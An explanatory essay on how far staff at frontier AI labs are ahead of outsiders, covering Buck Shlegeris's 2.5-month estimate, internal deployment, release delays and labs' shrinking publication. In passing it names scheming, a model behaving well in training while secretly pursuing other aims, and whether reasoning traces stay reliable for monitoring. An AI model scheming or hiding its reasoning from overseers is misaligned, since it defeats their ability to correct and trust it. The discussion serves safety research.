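# Inside Information at AI Labs: How Much Leaks Between Rivals and How Far Ahead of the Public Insiders Are

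## What is inside information at an AI lab, and who holds it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading examples, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Staff at these companies work with models that nobody outside can use, know how those models were made, and hear what their employer plans to do next. Inside information means whatever people at a lab know and the public does not, whether or not the law protects it. Some of it is trade secrets, which are valuable because they are secret and which their owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much of it is not. For example, an engineer's private view of how the company's leaders behave under pressure isn't a trade secret, but it may help an outsider more than knowing how a model was trained.

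The natural way to measure this advantage is as an information lead, the number of months by which an insider knows something before a given outsider does. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that working at a frontier lab would currently let him learn things two and a half months earlier than he otherwise would. That figure is an average over facts that stay private for very different lengths of time, from those that become public the day a model comes out to those that never do.

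### The life of a model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, a developer first collects and cleans data, then pretrains a model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. During pretraining, insiders know that the run is happening, how large it is and whether it is going well. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the things a lab would not want its competitors to have.

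In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may show it worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing power when the model is used. This probably makes progress harder for outsiders to judge, because they can estimate the size of a data centre from its buildings and power supply, but a better reward scheme leaves no such physical evidence.

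Labs often use a new model internally before any customer sees it. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code, generating training data or running experiments, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, while Charnock and colleagues also count models that customers can use, so long as they do privileged work inside the lab. The narrower definition is more useful for measuring an information lead, since customers can find out for themselves what a model on general sale can do.

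By this stage insiders use the model daily. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that its staff widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of development, and that those working with the preview version reported a fourfold gain in productivity on average. Outsiders often cannot be sure that a model was used internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since revised) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only as models that "appear" to have been used this way.

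Throughout this process, staff test the model for skill and for dangerous abilities, using both public and private benchmarks. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, examined Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this account relied substantially on internal evidence that the public could see only in summary, including test suites, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey.

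The release delay is the time between when a lab starts using a model internally and when the public learns what it can do. An announcement is enough to end the delay, even if the public can't use the model yet. Buck points out that Anthropic published evaluation results for Mythos one month after deploying it internally, when it had no plan to release the model. The release delay for Mythos was therefore about a month.

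Labs may never release some models in their original form. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to train a large base model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. Rivals can also distill a model once it is on the market, which is one reason for a lab not to release its largest one.

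### Four kinds of inside information

Most people think of inside information first as knowledge of what a model can do. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to claim that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. Anonymous sources are weak evidence for "far more powerful", but some public evidence supports the claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of mathematical results. Secrets about capabilities tend to come out because labs like to show off. Insiders can also misjudge capabilities. Buck recalls that the reception of ChatGPT surprised the people who built it, and that the quality of the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 surprised staff at American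 labs.

Knowledge of training methods goes out of date more slowly. An algorithmic insight is a training method or design choice that gives more capability for the same computing power, and a rival who learns of one can use it at once. Buck's examples include the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before DeepMind published them. He nevertheless ranks methods as the least useful inside information for someone working on safety, though a competitor would surely rank them near the top. His main reason for the low ranking is that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones and reveal a good deal about how training works. He concedes that the makers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their models may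 be close in capability while their methods lag further behind.

Buck lists safety work first, along with who can be trusted to do it. Lab employees know how their company trains a model to behave as intended, what goes wrong, and how colleagues respond when it does. For example, very little is public about character training, the part of training that shapes a model's personality and values. It is less clear how much this knowledge changes employees' views of the risks. Some told Buck it had moderately shifted theirs, and others said it had made no great difference.

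Facts about safety are also hard to separate from facts about method. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings between labs and outside evaluators, who said the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the lab regards as crucial intellectual property. This overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Inside information also includes plans and expectations, such as release dates, the next training run, and how computing power is split between research and customers. Google's troubles in 2026 show both the value and the limits of such knowledge. The company presented its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased at the start of August. The missed dates were public, but the explanation came from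 three DeepMind engineers, who told Nolan (2026), for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the company had failed to prioritize coding ability. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, so staff could in principle have known of the problem long before the public did. But an employee who read the internal schedule in May would presumably also have expected a June release, since internal plans show only what a company intends to do.

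### Who knows what

Within a single company, the chief executive sees the most. Technical employees see less because labs compartmentalise, limiting each person to the secrets their own work requires. Buck guesses that a well-connected outside researcher who takes a technical job still closes more than half of the knowledge gap with the chief executive. The fraction presumably varies with how strictly a lab separates its teams.

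Employees of one lab know a great deal about how frontier models work in general, but they have to wait for a rival's announcements like everyone else. They do hear rumours, and some of the best gossip Buck gets about one lab comes from friends at another.

Buck is a well-connected outsider who relies on semi-public information, meaning published material plus the rumours he hears through friends. Lab staff who work on safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally let slip what seem to be important proprietary facts. The general public has only announcements and newspapers, so an insider can learn a fact a few weeks before Buck does and many months before the public.

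Evaluators and regulators do not fit neatly into this order. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That access put METR's staff ahead of almost all other outsiders for a few weeks, but they are not free to repeat everything they learn. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, partly because they fear that an evaluator who works inside one lab will take its secrets to another. Under one proposal, lab employees would watch evaluators work.

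Governments also receive some reports. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify which facts about internal deployments they must disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting difficulty as circular, because a regulator needs information to oversee internal systems but could compel a company to provide it only through oversight.

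### How labs stopped publishing

The gap between the inner and outer circles used to be smaller. Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that for about a decade, technology companies recruited academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Under that arrangement, Google published its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. The success of ChatGPT made companies less willing to publish. By February 2024, Google was sharing little about how Gemini worked, and OpenAI very little about its most advanced work. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities. Meta was the exception, publishing its research and releasing models that almost anyone could use.

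In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats one DeepMind researcher's remark that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

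Meta then stopped being an exception. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that the company had added a review for papers from FAIR, its fundamental research group. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, considered resigning, partly over a rival appointment, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its open-source strategy.

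*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual score of what AI developers disclose, found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new criteria and scored several companies for the first time in 2025. But individual cases also suggest that developers are disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with the documents for Gemini 2.5.

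The other count comes from the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis, whose team searched for papers led by staff of 317 AI start-ups valued at over a billion dollars. More than half of the companies had none. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The team did not count blog posts and technical reports, where much of what AI companies publish now appears. The article also gives a commercial reason for not publishing. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from its patent, whereas Google patented parts of the transformer and, one researcher said, nobody paid for it.

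Restrictions now cover what employees may say as well as papers. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind's London staff were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on their public statements.

### Two different gaps

A lab's lead over the public is separate from its lead over other labs. Suppose Lab A gets a new capability working in January, Lab B does so in February, and each keeps its model private for six months. Lab A is one month ahead of Lab B and six months ahead of the public, which learns of the capability in July. If both labs cut their delay to one month, Lab A's lead over the public shrinks from six months to one, while its lead over Lab B stays at one month.

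Competition links the gap between labs to the gap between insiders and the public. A lab with a rival one month behind loses customers if it delays a release, and Buck argues that this has pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them. He expects longer delays if one company pulls clearly ahead. By that reasoning, a close race should keep the public well informed.

But some motives for holding back apply to every lab. Stix and colleagues argue that a lab may gain more by using its best system to speed up its own research than by selling access to it. Every lab also faces the risk that rivals will distill its model, or that it will release something it cannot control. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected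 public release. If Mills's sources are right, Anthropic and OpenAI were both well ahead of their own public products in November 2026, so the two could be close to each other and still far ahead of everyone else.

Two labs can also be equally advanced without knowing it. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to make models reason step by step, and Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed the other companies already knew. He believes relatively little has ever been common knowledge across the labs but unknown to the public. If so, a small gap between labs mostly means that their models are similarly capable, and their employees may know little more about each other's work than a well-connected outsider does.

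Outsiders can directly measure the catch-up lag, the time a rival takes to match a capability that another lab has shown in public. The research group Epoch AI makes this easier by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A rival that matches a new model after three months may have started work on the day of the announcement, or may have already had an equally good model that it hadn't released.

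## How many months ahead of outsiders is a lab employee?

The guess of two and a half months comes from a post that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research drafted and a co-author, Anders, edited. They take unusual care to define the number, which doesn't mean quite what a reader would first assume.

### The crystal-ball question

Buck estimates that learning the private information employees normally get at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would be as valuable to him as seeing everything he would know 2.5 months from now. He also asked some lab employees, and their median view was similar.

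The ball shows semi-public information, so it includes the rumours that would reach Buck over the next two and a half months as well as whatever the labs publish. A ball that showed only announcements would have to show them from further ahead to be worth as much as the job. He judges information by how useful it is for making AI go well, so he wants to know how capable AI will become, how companies will train and deploy powerful systems, and which safety measures are promising. An investor or a rival lab would value the same facts differently. He counts only information, and leaves out the separate benefit of using the newest models to speed up one's own research.

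The 2.5-month figure therefore equates the value of the ball with the value of the job, and nobody could check it by looking up when particular facts became public. The ball shows only what becomes public, but for every lab, while the job shows one lab in depth, including facts that never become public. Suppose an engineer learns of a training method that her company will keep secret for five years, and hears nothing early about the other labs. Nothing she learned becomes public 2.5 months later, but her job could still be worth as much as the ball.

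### Where the advantage comes from

Buck ranks the kinds of knowledge behind the 2.5 months but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. He puts safety practice first, including how a company prevents misuse and how it trains models to behave as intended. His main example is character training. He would like to know how labs combine it with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, because the details could matter for judging the risk of scheming, in which a model behaves well in training while secretly pursuing other aims.

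Labs guard their alignment methods so closely that it is a little odd. A commenter on the post pointed out that these methods seem less commercially sensitive than methods for raising capability, and that the moral case for publishing them is stronger. In *Notes*, Tan (2026) suggests that labs probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish, because it is too closely tied to their post-training secrets. He suspects this is why an Anthropic post about shaping Claude's motivations gave so little detail. This is a guess, but it fits the complaint described above that the information needed to judge a model's risk overlaps with what labs regard as intellectual property.

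Another commenter replied that character training is already fairly open, since OpenAI writes about its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' characters. This only partly answers Buck, because he is missing the details of how a lab trains a model to behave as intended. The commenter also mentioned an open implementation of character training, which would help more if it resembles what the labs do in-house.

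Corporate attitudes belong in the same group. They are hard to judge from outside and hard to generalise from one company to another, so someone who has worked at Anthropic for years may have little idea how OpenAI's managers would behave.

Model capabilities come second, and the best examples are old. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and, by Buck's count, kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. During those months, an OpenAI employee knew something important that Buck did not. He thinks labs now release models too soon after finishing them for this to happen much.

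Events in 2026 cast some doubt on that premise. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay, says that Anthropic had by then used Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public, and that the US government had delayed the release of Claude Fable through export controls and restricted the release of GPT-5.6. Outsiders had Anthropic's evaluation results after a month, as Buck could point out, but someone who has worked with a model every day for four months has also learned things that test results don't show, such as where it tends to fail. The essay also says that full public deployment is valuable for understanding what AIs can really do. If long delays become normal again, capabilities should count for more in the estimate than Buck allowed.

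Algorithms and architecture come last. Buck doubts that labs have many technical secrets, or that the ones they have matter much for safety. He doesn't think any publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, is important for understanding alignment. He argues that most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on the exact settings or algorithms used in training. He is reasoning from published methods, and unpublished ones could be different. He accepts that another important secret might emerge.

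He also lists some past exceptions. Besides the scaling laws and the reasoning method described earlier, he believes OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains in capability. Labs presumably have little reason to announce a disappointment, so insiders may keep their lead longer on negative results than on successes.

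One of the things Buck most wants to know is also technical. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and safety researchers read those steps for signs of what a model is doing. Training the final answer to look good may also affect those steps, which would make them less reliable evidence. Buck would like to know how strong this effect is in the best models. Only someone who knows how a lab trains its reasoning models could tell him, so his lowest-ranked category contains at least one fact he would value highly.

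### How far ahead is the chief executive?

Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between outsiders and the chief executive. Combined with his main estimate that the employee is 2.5 months ahead of outsiders, this suggests that the chief executive is less than five months ahead. The chief executive's lead would be about 4.2 months if the employee closes 60% of the gap (2.5 ÷ 0.6), and about 3.1 months if the employee closes 80%.

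This calculation assumes that every month of foresight is worth the same. "More than half" is a share of the information, which may differ from the share of the months. Suppose each extra month is worth less than the one before, so that the value of seeing n months ahead grows with the square root of n. The employee's information is then worth √2.5, or about 1.58 units. If that is exactly half of what the chief executive has, the chief executive has 3.16 units, or ten months. Now suppose later months are worth more, because the big surprises are there, and value grows with the square of n. The employee then has 6.25 units and the chief executive has 12.5, which is a lead of only about 3.5 months. Both curves are invented, but they show how much the five-month estimate depends on the value assigned to each month.

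Chief executives and engineers also know different kinds of things. A chief executive may know about negotiations with governments or investors that never become public, and that knowledge can't be measured as a lead of some number of months. An engineer may know more than the chief executive about why a training run is going badly.

In *Reflections on OpenAI*, former OpenAI engineer French-Owen gives one account of how much an ordinary employee there sees. According to Gizmodo's summary, *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, the company strictly separates information into different Slack workspaces with layers of permissions. French-Owen also writes that the best research managers connect many separate research efforts into a bigger training run. Those managers presumably have a much fuller picture than the researchers whose work they combine.

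*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to work at a lab, is more pessimistic about how much junior staff will learn. Its author expects labs to restrict key information to senior researchers for fear of leaks, and to tighten access as the stakes rise. Buck's "more than half" is a guess about what labs do now, so they could both be right. If they are, junior staff will learn less when the information is most valuable.

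### Objections to the estimate

Some commenters on Buck and Anders' post suggested that 2.5 months is too low. One argued that someone who could read everything inside a lab would still learn less than an employee, who can run experiments or question the people who ran them. The commenter compared this to the distinction in reinforcement learning between on-policy learners, which learn from the results of their own actions, and off-policy learners, which learn from a record of actions taken by others.

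Buck might say that this falls outside his question, since he set aside access to new models as a separate advantage. But the result of an experiment is information, and the crystal ball can only show him answers to questions that somebody else thought to ask or that he could investigate from outside. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post that weighs up jobs at frontier labs, supports the objection. It argues that many kinds of safety research benefit massively from privileged access to frontier models and infrastructure, and that being close to the work gives detailed understanding of how development happens. So the estimate is probably too low for a researcher who would use that access. It needs less correction for somebody on the policy team, who would run few experiments.

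A second commenter wrote that people inside a lab think about and work on an idea for years before the lab knows it will succeed, and found this a far better guide than Twitter posts. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, supports this in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He recalls that OpenAI had been working on reasoning "for years" and that rivals then took it up within a few months.

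Knowing years in advance that a lab is trying an idea is worth much less than knowing a month in advance that the idea works, though this is easy to forget in hindsight. The commenter conceded that some of the ideas never work and that labs neglect others that turn out to be important. An OpenAI employee in the early years of the reasoning project would have known about it, but also about other projects that failed, and couldn't have been sure which would succeed.

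McGrew gives another example, in which the value of inside information is easier to estimate. While training o1, OpenAI's staff knew they wanted the model to use tools, such as web search, as part of its reasoning. It took them six months to build this and release it in o3, so an insider knew the plan about six months early. But McGrew calls the step "pretty obvious", so a good outside researcher could probably have guessed it, and the insider mostly gained confidence.

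Another objection is that 2.5 months may be too high, because working at a lab can have a drawback that a crystal ball doesn't. A commenter argued that it can make a person worse at understanding some things, because employees who are sure they hold the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it. The commenter compared them to established companies that knew about the start-ups challenging them but thought them irrelevant.

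There is some evidence, though not much, that working at a lab blinds people to developments elsewhere. OpenAI mistakenly believed that its rivals already knew about its reasoning method, which shows that insiders can misjudge other labs, although in that case they overrated the competition. Insiders' surprise at DeepSeek v3 is better evidence, but the model surprised most outsiders too. Proving the claim would require a case where outsiders saw something coming and insiders dismissed it.

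The commenters also argued about whether open-weight models are evidence that labs have few secrets, as Buck suggests. One had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from the wider research world, and couldn't reconcile this with open models being so close behind. Perhaps distillation explains more of the open models' performance than Buck suggests, the models are worse than they look, or the secrets don't matter much.

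A different commenter rejected the premise, arguing that open models do well on coding and agentic tasks because their makers concentrate on them, and that their scores are inflated because test questions have leaked into their training data. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, gives this some support. It found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, where developers cannot have trained on the questions. This objection weakens one of Buck's arguments, but the commenter still agreed with him that labs have little secret technique at present, and attributed most of their lead to computing power.

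### Other guesses

People who follow the industry often estimate, usually tentatively, that a lab's internal models are about six months ahead of its released ones. But if OpenAI's staff had models six months ahead of anything on the market, it is hard to see why they would want a rival's coding tool for their work. Internal models may also be less polished, since much of what makes a model pleasant to use comes from post-training late in development. An experimental system can be months ahead in competition mathematics and still be of little use for anything else.

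Six months for models and 2.5 months for everything could both be right, because a large lead at one company can average out to a small one across the field. If an employee is six months ahead of the public on one of three equally interesting labs and level with the public on the other two, her average lead is two months. This calculation is crude because it counts only early knowledge of models and compares her with the public instead of with Buck.

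Executives' descriptions are vaguer. In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told *Fortune* that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*. OpenAI released o1 that September, and by Buck's account, the company had already known about it for months when Murati spoke. She may have meant models in general, since o1 was much better only in some areas. She was also explaining OpenAI's strategy of involving the public in AI development, and a small gap fit that explanation.

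Some leads are short because labs build things quickly. Gizmodo reports that French-Owen's team launched OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in seven weeks, so nobody could have had a long lead on the finished product, although staff may have known about the underlying model for longer. French-Owen adds that OpenAI "changes direction on a dime", so even an accurate account of its plans may soon be out of date.

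### Whose lead, and when?

Buck says he isn't very sure of his answer and would like somebody to do a proper survey. He doesn't report how many employees he asked, and the people he knows at labs are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. He also can't judge how important secrets are if he has never heard of them. His contacts can do so for their own companies, so their rough agreement with him is some evidence for his answer, but they had to guess how much he already knew.

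Most journalists, civil servants and academics are less well connected than Buck, so they trail lab employees by his 2.5 months plus their own lag behind him. If these lags can be added, a policy analyst who hears things three months after Buck would be 5.5 months behind an employee.

Each month of lead also matters more when AI progresses faster, since at double the speed, 2.5 months would contain as much news as five months used to. Buck expected the lead to shrink while the race between labs stayed close, and to grow if it didn't. Labs are also selling more finished products, such as coding agents and research assistants, and outsiders learn less about the underlying model from these than from direct access. Buck thinks he currently learns enough from outside to make reasonable decisions. He worries about a period of very fast progress in which labs delay releases and gossip stops. Being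 two months behind could then make much of his research irrelevant, and the public might get a say only after the important decisions had become irreversible.

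## How long do labs use new models before the public hears of them?

Buck attributes only a small part of the 2.5 months to model capabilities because he believes labs now release models soon after finishing them. Outsiders can check this for very few models because labs rarely publish when staff began using a model. The best-documented cases follow.

| Model | Ready or in use inside the lab | Capabilities disclosed | Released to the public |
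|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pretraining finished in August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| o1 (OpenAI), reported as Q* | Work under way by November 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Training between about late January and late April 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024, with an updated version in October |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Early version in use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | General release withheld; a successor, Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026 |
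| OpenAI's internal mathematics model | In use by 1 September 2026 | Mathematical results from 8 September 2026 | Still unreleased on 6 October 2026 |

The delays are hard to compare because the first column mixes different kinds of dates. For GPT-4, the seven months run from the end of pretraining, when OpenAI's staff had only a base model. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release. So nobody at OpenAI had the finished product for the full seven months before release. Buck would still have liked to know in August 2022 how intelligent the base model was.

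The ten months for o1 start in November 2023, when the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*. This is a minimum, because the project may have been producing results before anyone outside heard of it. But a promising research project isn't a finished model, and well-connected outsiders had at least heard the project's name and some rumours, accurate or not.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most disputed case. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Sonnet had been trained 9–12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and he didn't specify which he meant. The delay between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, and six to nine if he meant the October one. He also didn't say whether "training" included post-training. If it did, Anthropic had an essentially finished model for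 all that time. If he meant only pretraining, the delay should be compared with GPT-4's seven months. Amodei was comparing Sonnet with a DeepSeek model, not discussing release delays. His remark is compatible with a quick or a slow release, so it is poor evidence for any trend.

The dates for Mythos are much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives 24 February as the day a first early version became available for internal use. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, so the release delay was six weeks, somewhat longer than the month that Buck gives. Some employees knew earlier still. Anthropic reports that it saw early signs of very strong general capabilities during training and was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely.

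OpenAI's mathematics model has the shortest delay in the table, but also the least certain starting date. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, quotes OpenAI's account of the previous week. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, had been solved. It had also seen a "step change" in its internal model's performance, so it set the model to work on all the unsolved prize problems. The model's agents found the proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours, and the public learned of it three days later. But OpenAI's staff must have noticed the step change before 1 September, so the release delay was at least a week.

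### What became of Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Two months later it released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same trained parameters according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two. Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 was for trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Bonifacic's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, is therefore right about most uses, although the public got a successor to the withheld model rather than that model itself.

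On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and the company disabled them for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Because the suspension came after the release, outsiders already had Anthropic's test results and three days of their own experience with the models.

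Anthropic has kept the division into two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes one model offered as Fable to all users and as Mythos to organisations that Anthropic has vetted for work in cybersecurity or biomedicine.

### Hearing about a model and being able to use it

The public can wait for access to a model long after its test results are published, as happened with Mythos. The test results were published 42 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 wasn't released until day 105. Before 2026, labs usually published a model's test results and released the model at the same time, as with GPT-4 and o1. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available.

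Whether the announcement date or the release date matters depends on what the outsider wants to do. Someone forecasting AI progress could take Mythos into account in April, but a researcher who wanted to run experiments on a model of that strength had to wait until June. A dataset that recorded only release dates would therefore put the forecaster's lag at three and a half months instead of six weeks.

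Neither event has to be complete. When OpenAI published its results in October, it disclosed a great deal about one ability. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counted 722 papers from a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* added summaries of the model's reasoning on ten results, figures on how many problems it had attempted, and an estimate that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician could learn a lot from this, but it was less use to anyone who wanted to know how well the model wrote software or whether it did what its users intended. By contrast, the card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers software engineering, cybersecurity, alignment and much else.

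Access can be partial in the same way. When Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. The public got most of the new model's abilities in June, but not its cyber capabilities. On 9 November, eight and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the company still reserved its strongest cyber capabilities for organisations it had vetted. That wait is already longer than the seven months for GPT-4. A single model can therefore have a short release delay, a moderate wait for general access and a very long wait for one skill.

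### Are the delays getting shorter?

In the table, release delays fall from seven and ten months to six weeks or less. Part of that drop comes from a change in the starting date used to measure the delay. If Anthropic finished pretraining Mythos Preview two months before staff began using it (an invented figure), the delay comparable to GPT-4's would be about three and a half months. That is still half of GPT-4's delay, so I expect better data would still show some decline, but five cases are too few to establish its size.

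A more serious problem is that the table can include only models that outsiders have heard of. It would omit a model that a lab has used for a year without telling anyone, even though that model would have the longest delay of all. In the recent cases, the company also had a reason to disclose the model, either to warn software makers or to announce a proof.

Competition is the main reason to expect short delays, and Buck doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. Funding is another. A start-up founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, which they do by showing investors growing revenue. Other participants mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that rivalry can speed up disclosure even when a lab has nothing to sell yet, since a rumour about other people's results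 prompted OpenAI to try the problem.

Stix and colleagues expect competition to have the opposite effect once models can do AI research. Researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour. The first company to automate their work can use its models to build better ones and pull further ahead of its rivals. Selling access would give those rivals the same help. They think labs may therefore sell less access to outsiders, and that some systems could only ever be used internally.

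Limited computing power strengthens this argument. A researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. On those figures, a lab would have to charge customers ten times its costs for selling access to be as profitable as using the model for its own research. Some customers might pay that much, but the most likely ones are other AI labs, which the lab would least like to help.

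Labs have shown little sign so far of cutting back on sales. Anthropic lowered its prices when it released Fable 5.2, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted the computing power for itself. But the prediction by Stix and colleagues is about a leading lab whose models greatly speed up its research. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research, so that condition may not have been met yet.

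Labs also have reason to withhold a model to prevent distillation, in which rivals train their own models on its outputs, but they can use safeguards instead. Fable 5, for example, has classifiers, automatic filters that check for attempts to copy it this way. If such filters work well, a lab can sell a model it would otherwise have withheld, but if rivals can still train on the outputs of each release, the case for delay is stronger.

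Dangerous capabilities lengthen the public's wait for access to a model, but not necessarily its wait to hear about the model. Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't know about. Anthropic withheld the model largely for this reason, and stressed that its own safety policy had not required it to. It had to tell the partners who would fix the flaws about the model, and it chose to tell everyone else at the same time. A lab that withholds a model to speed up its own research has no such reason to announce it. This motive is more worrying for outsiders, because they could lack both access to the model and knowledge that it exists.

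### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, and asked whether labs would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

In the split mentioned earlier, ten of the 20 participants who answered clearly expected internal use and four expected public deployment. The other six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company, or that labs would sell weaker versions and keep the full ones. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, but not necessarily from the government.

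The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for participants who expected advanced coding or research capabilities to be "increasingly reserved" for companies or governments. The two numbers are compatible, because someone who expects labs to sell weakened models could count towards the 17 but not the ten.

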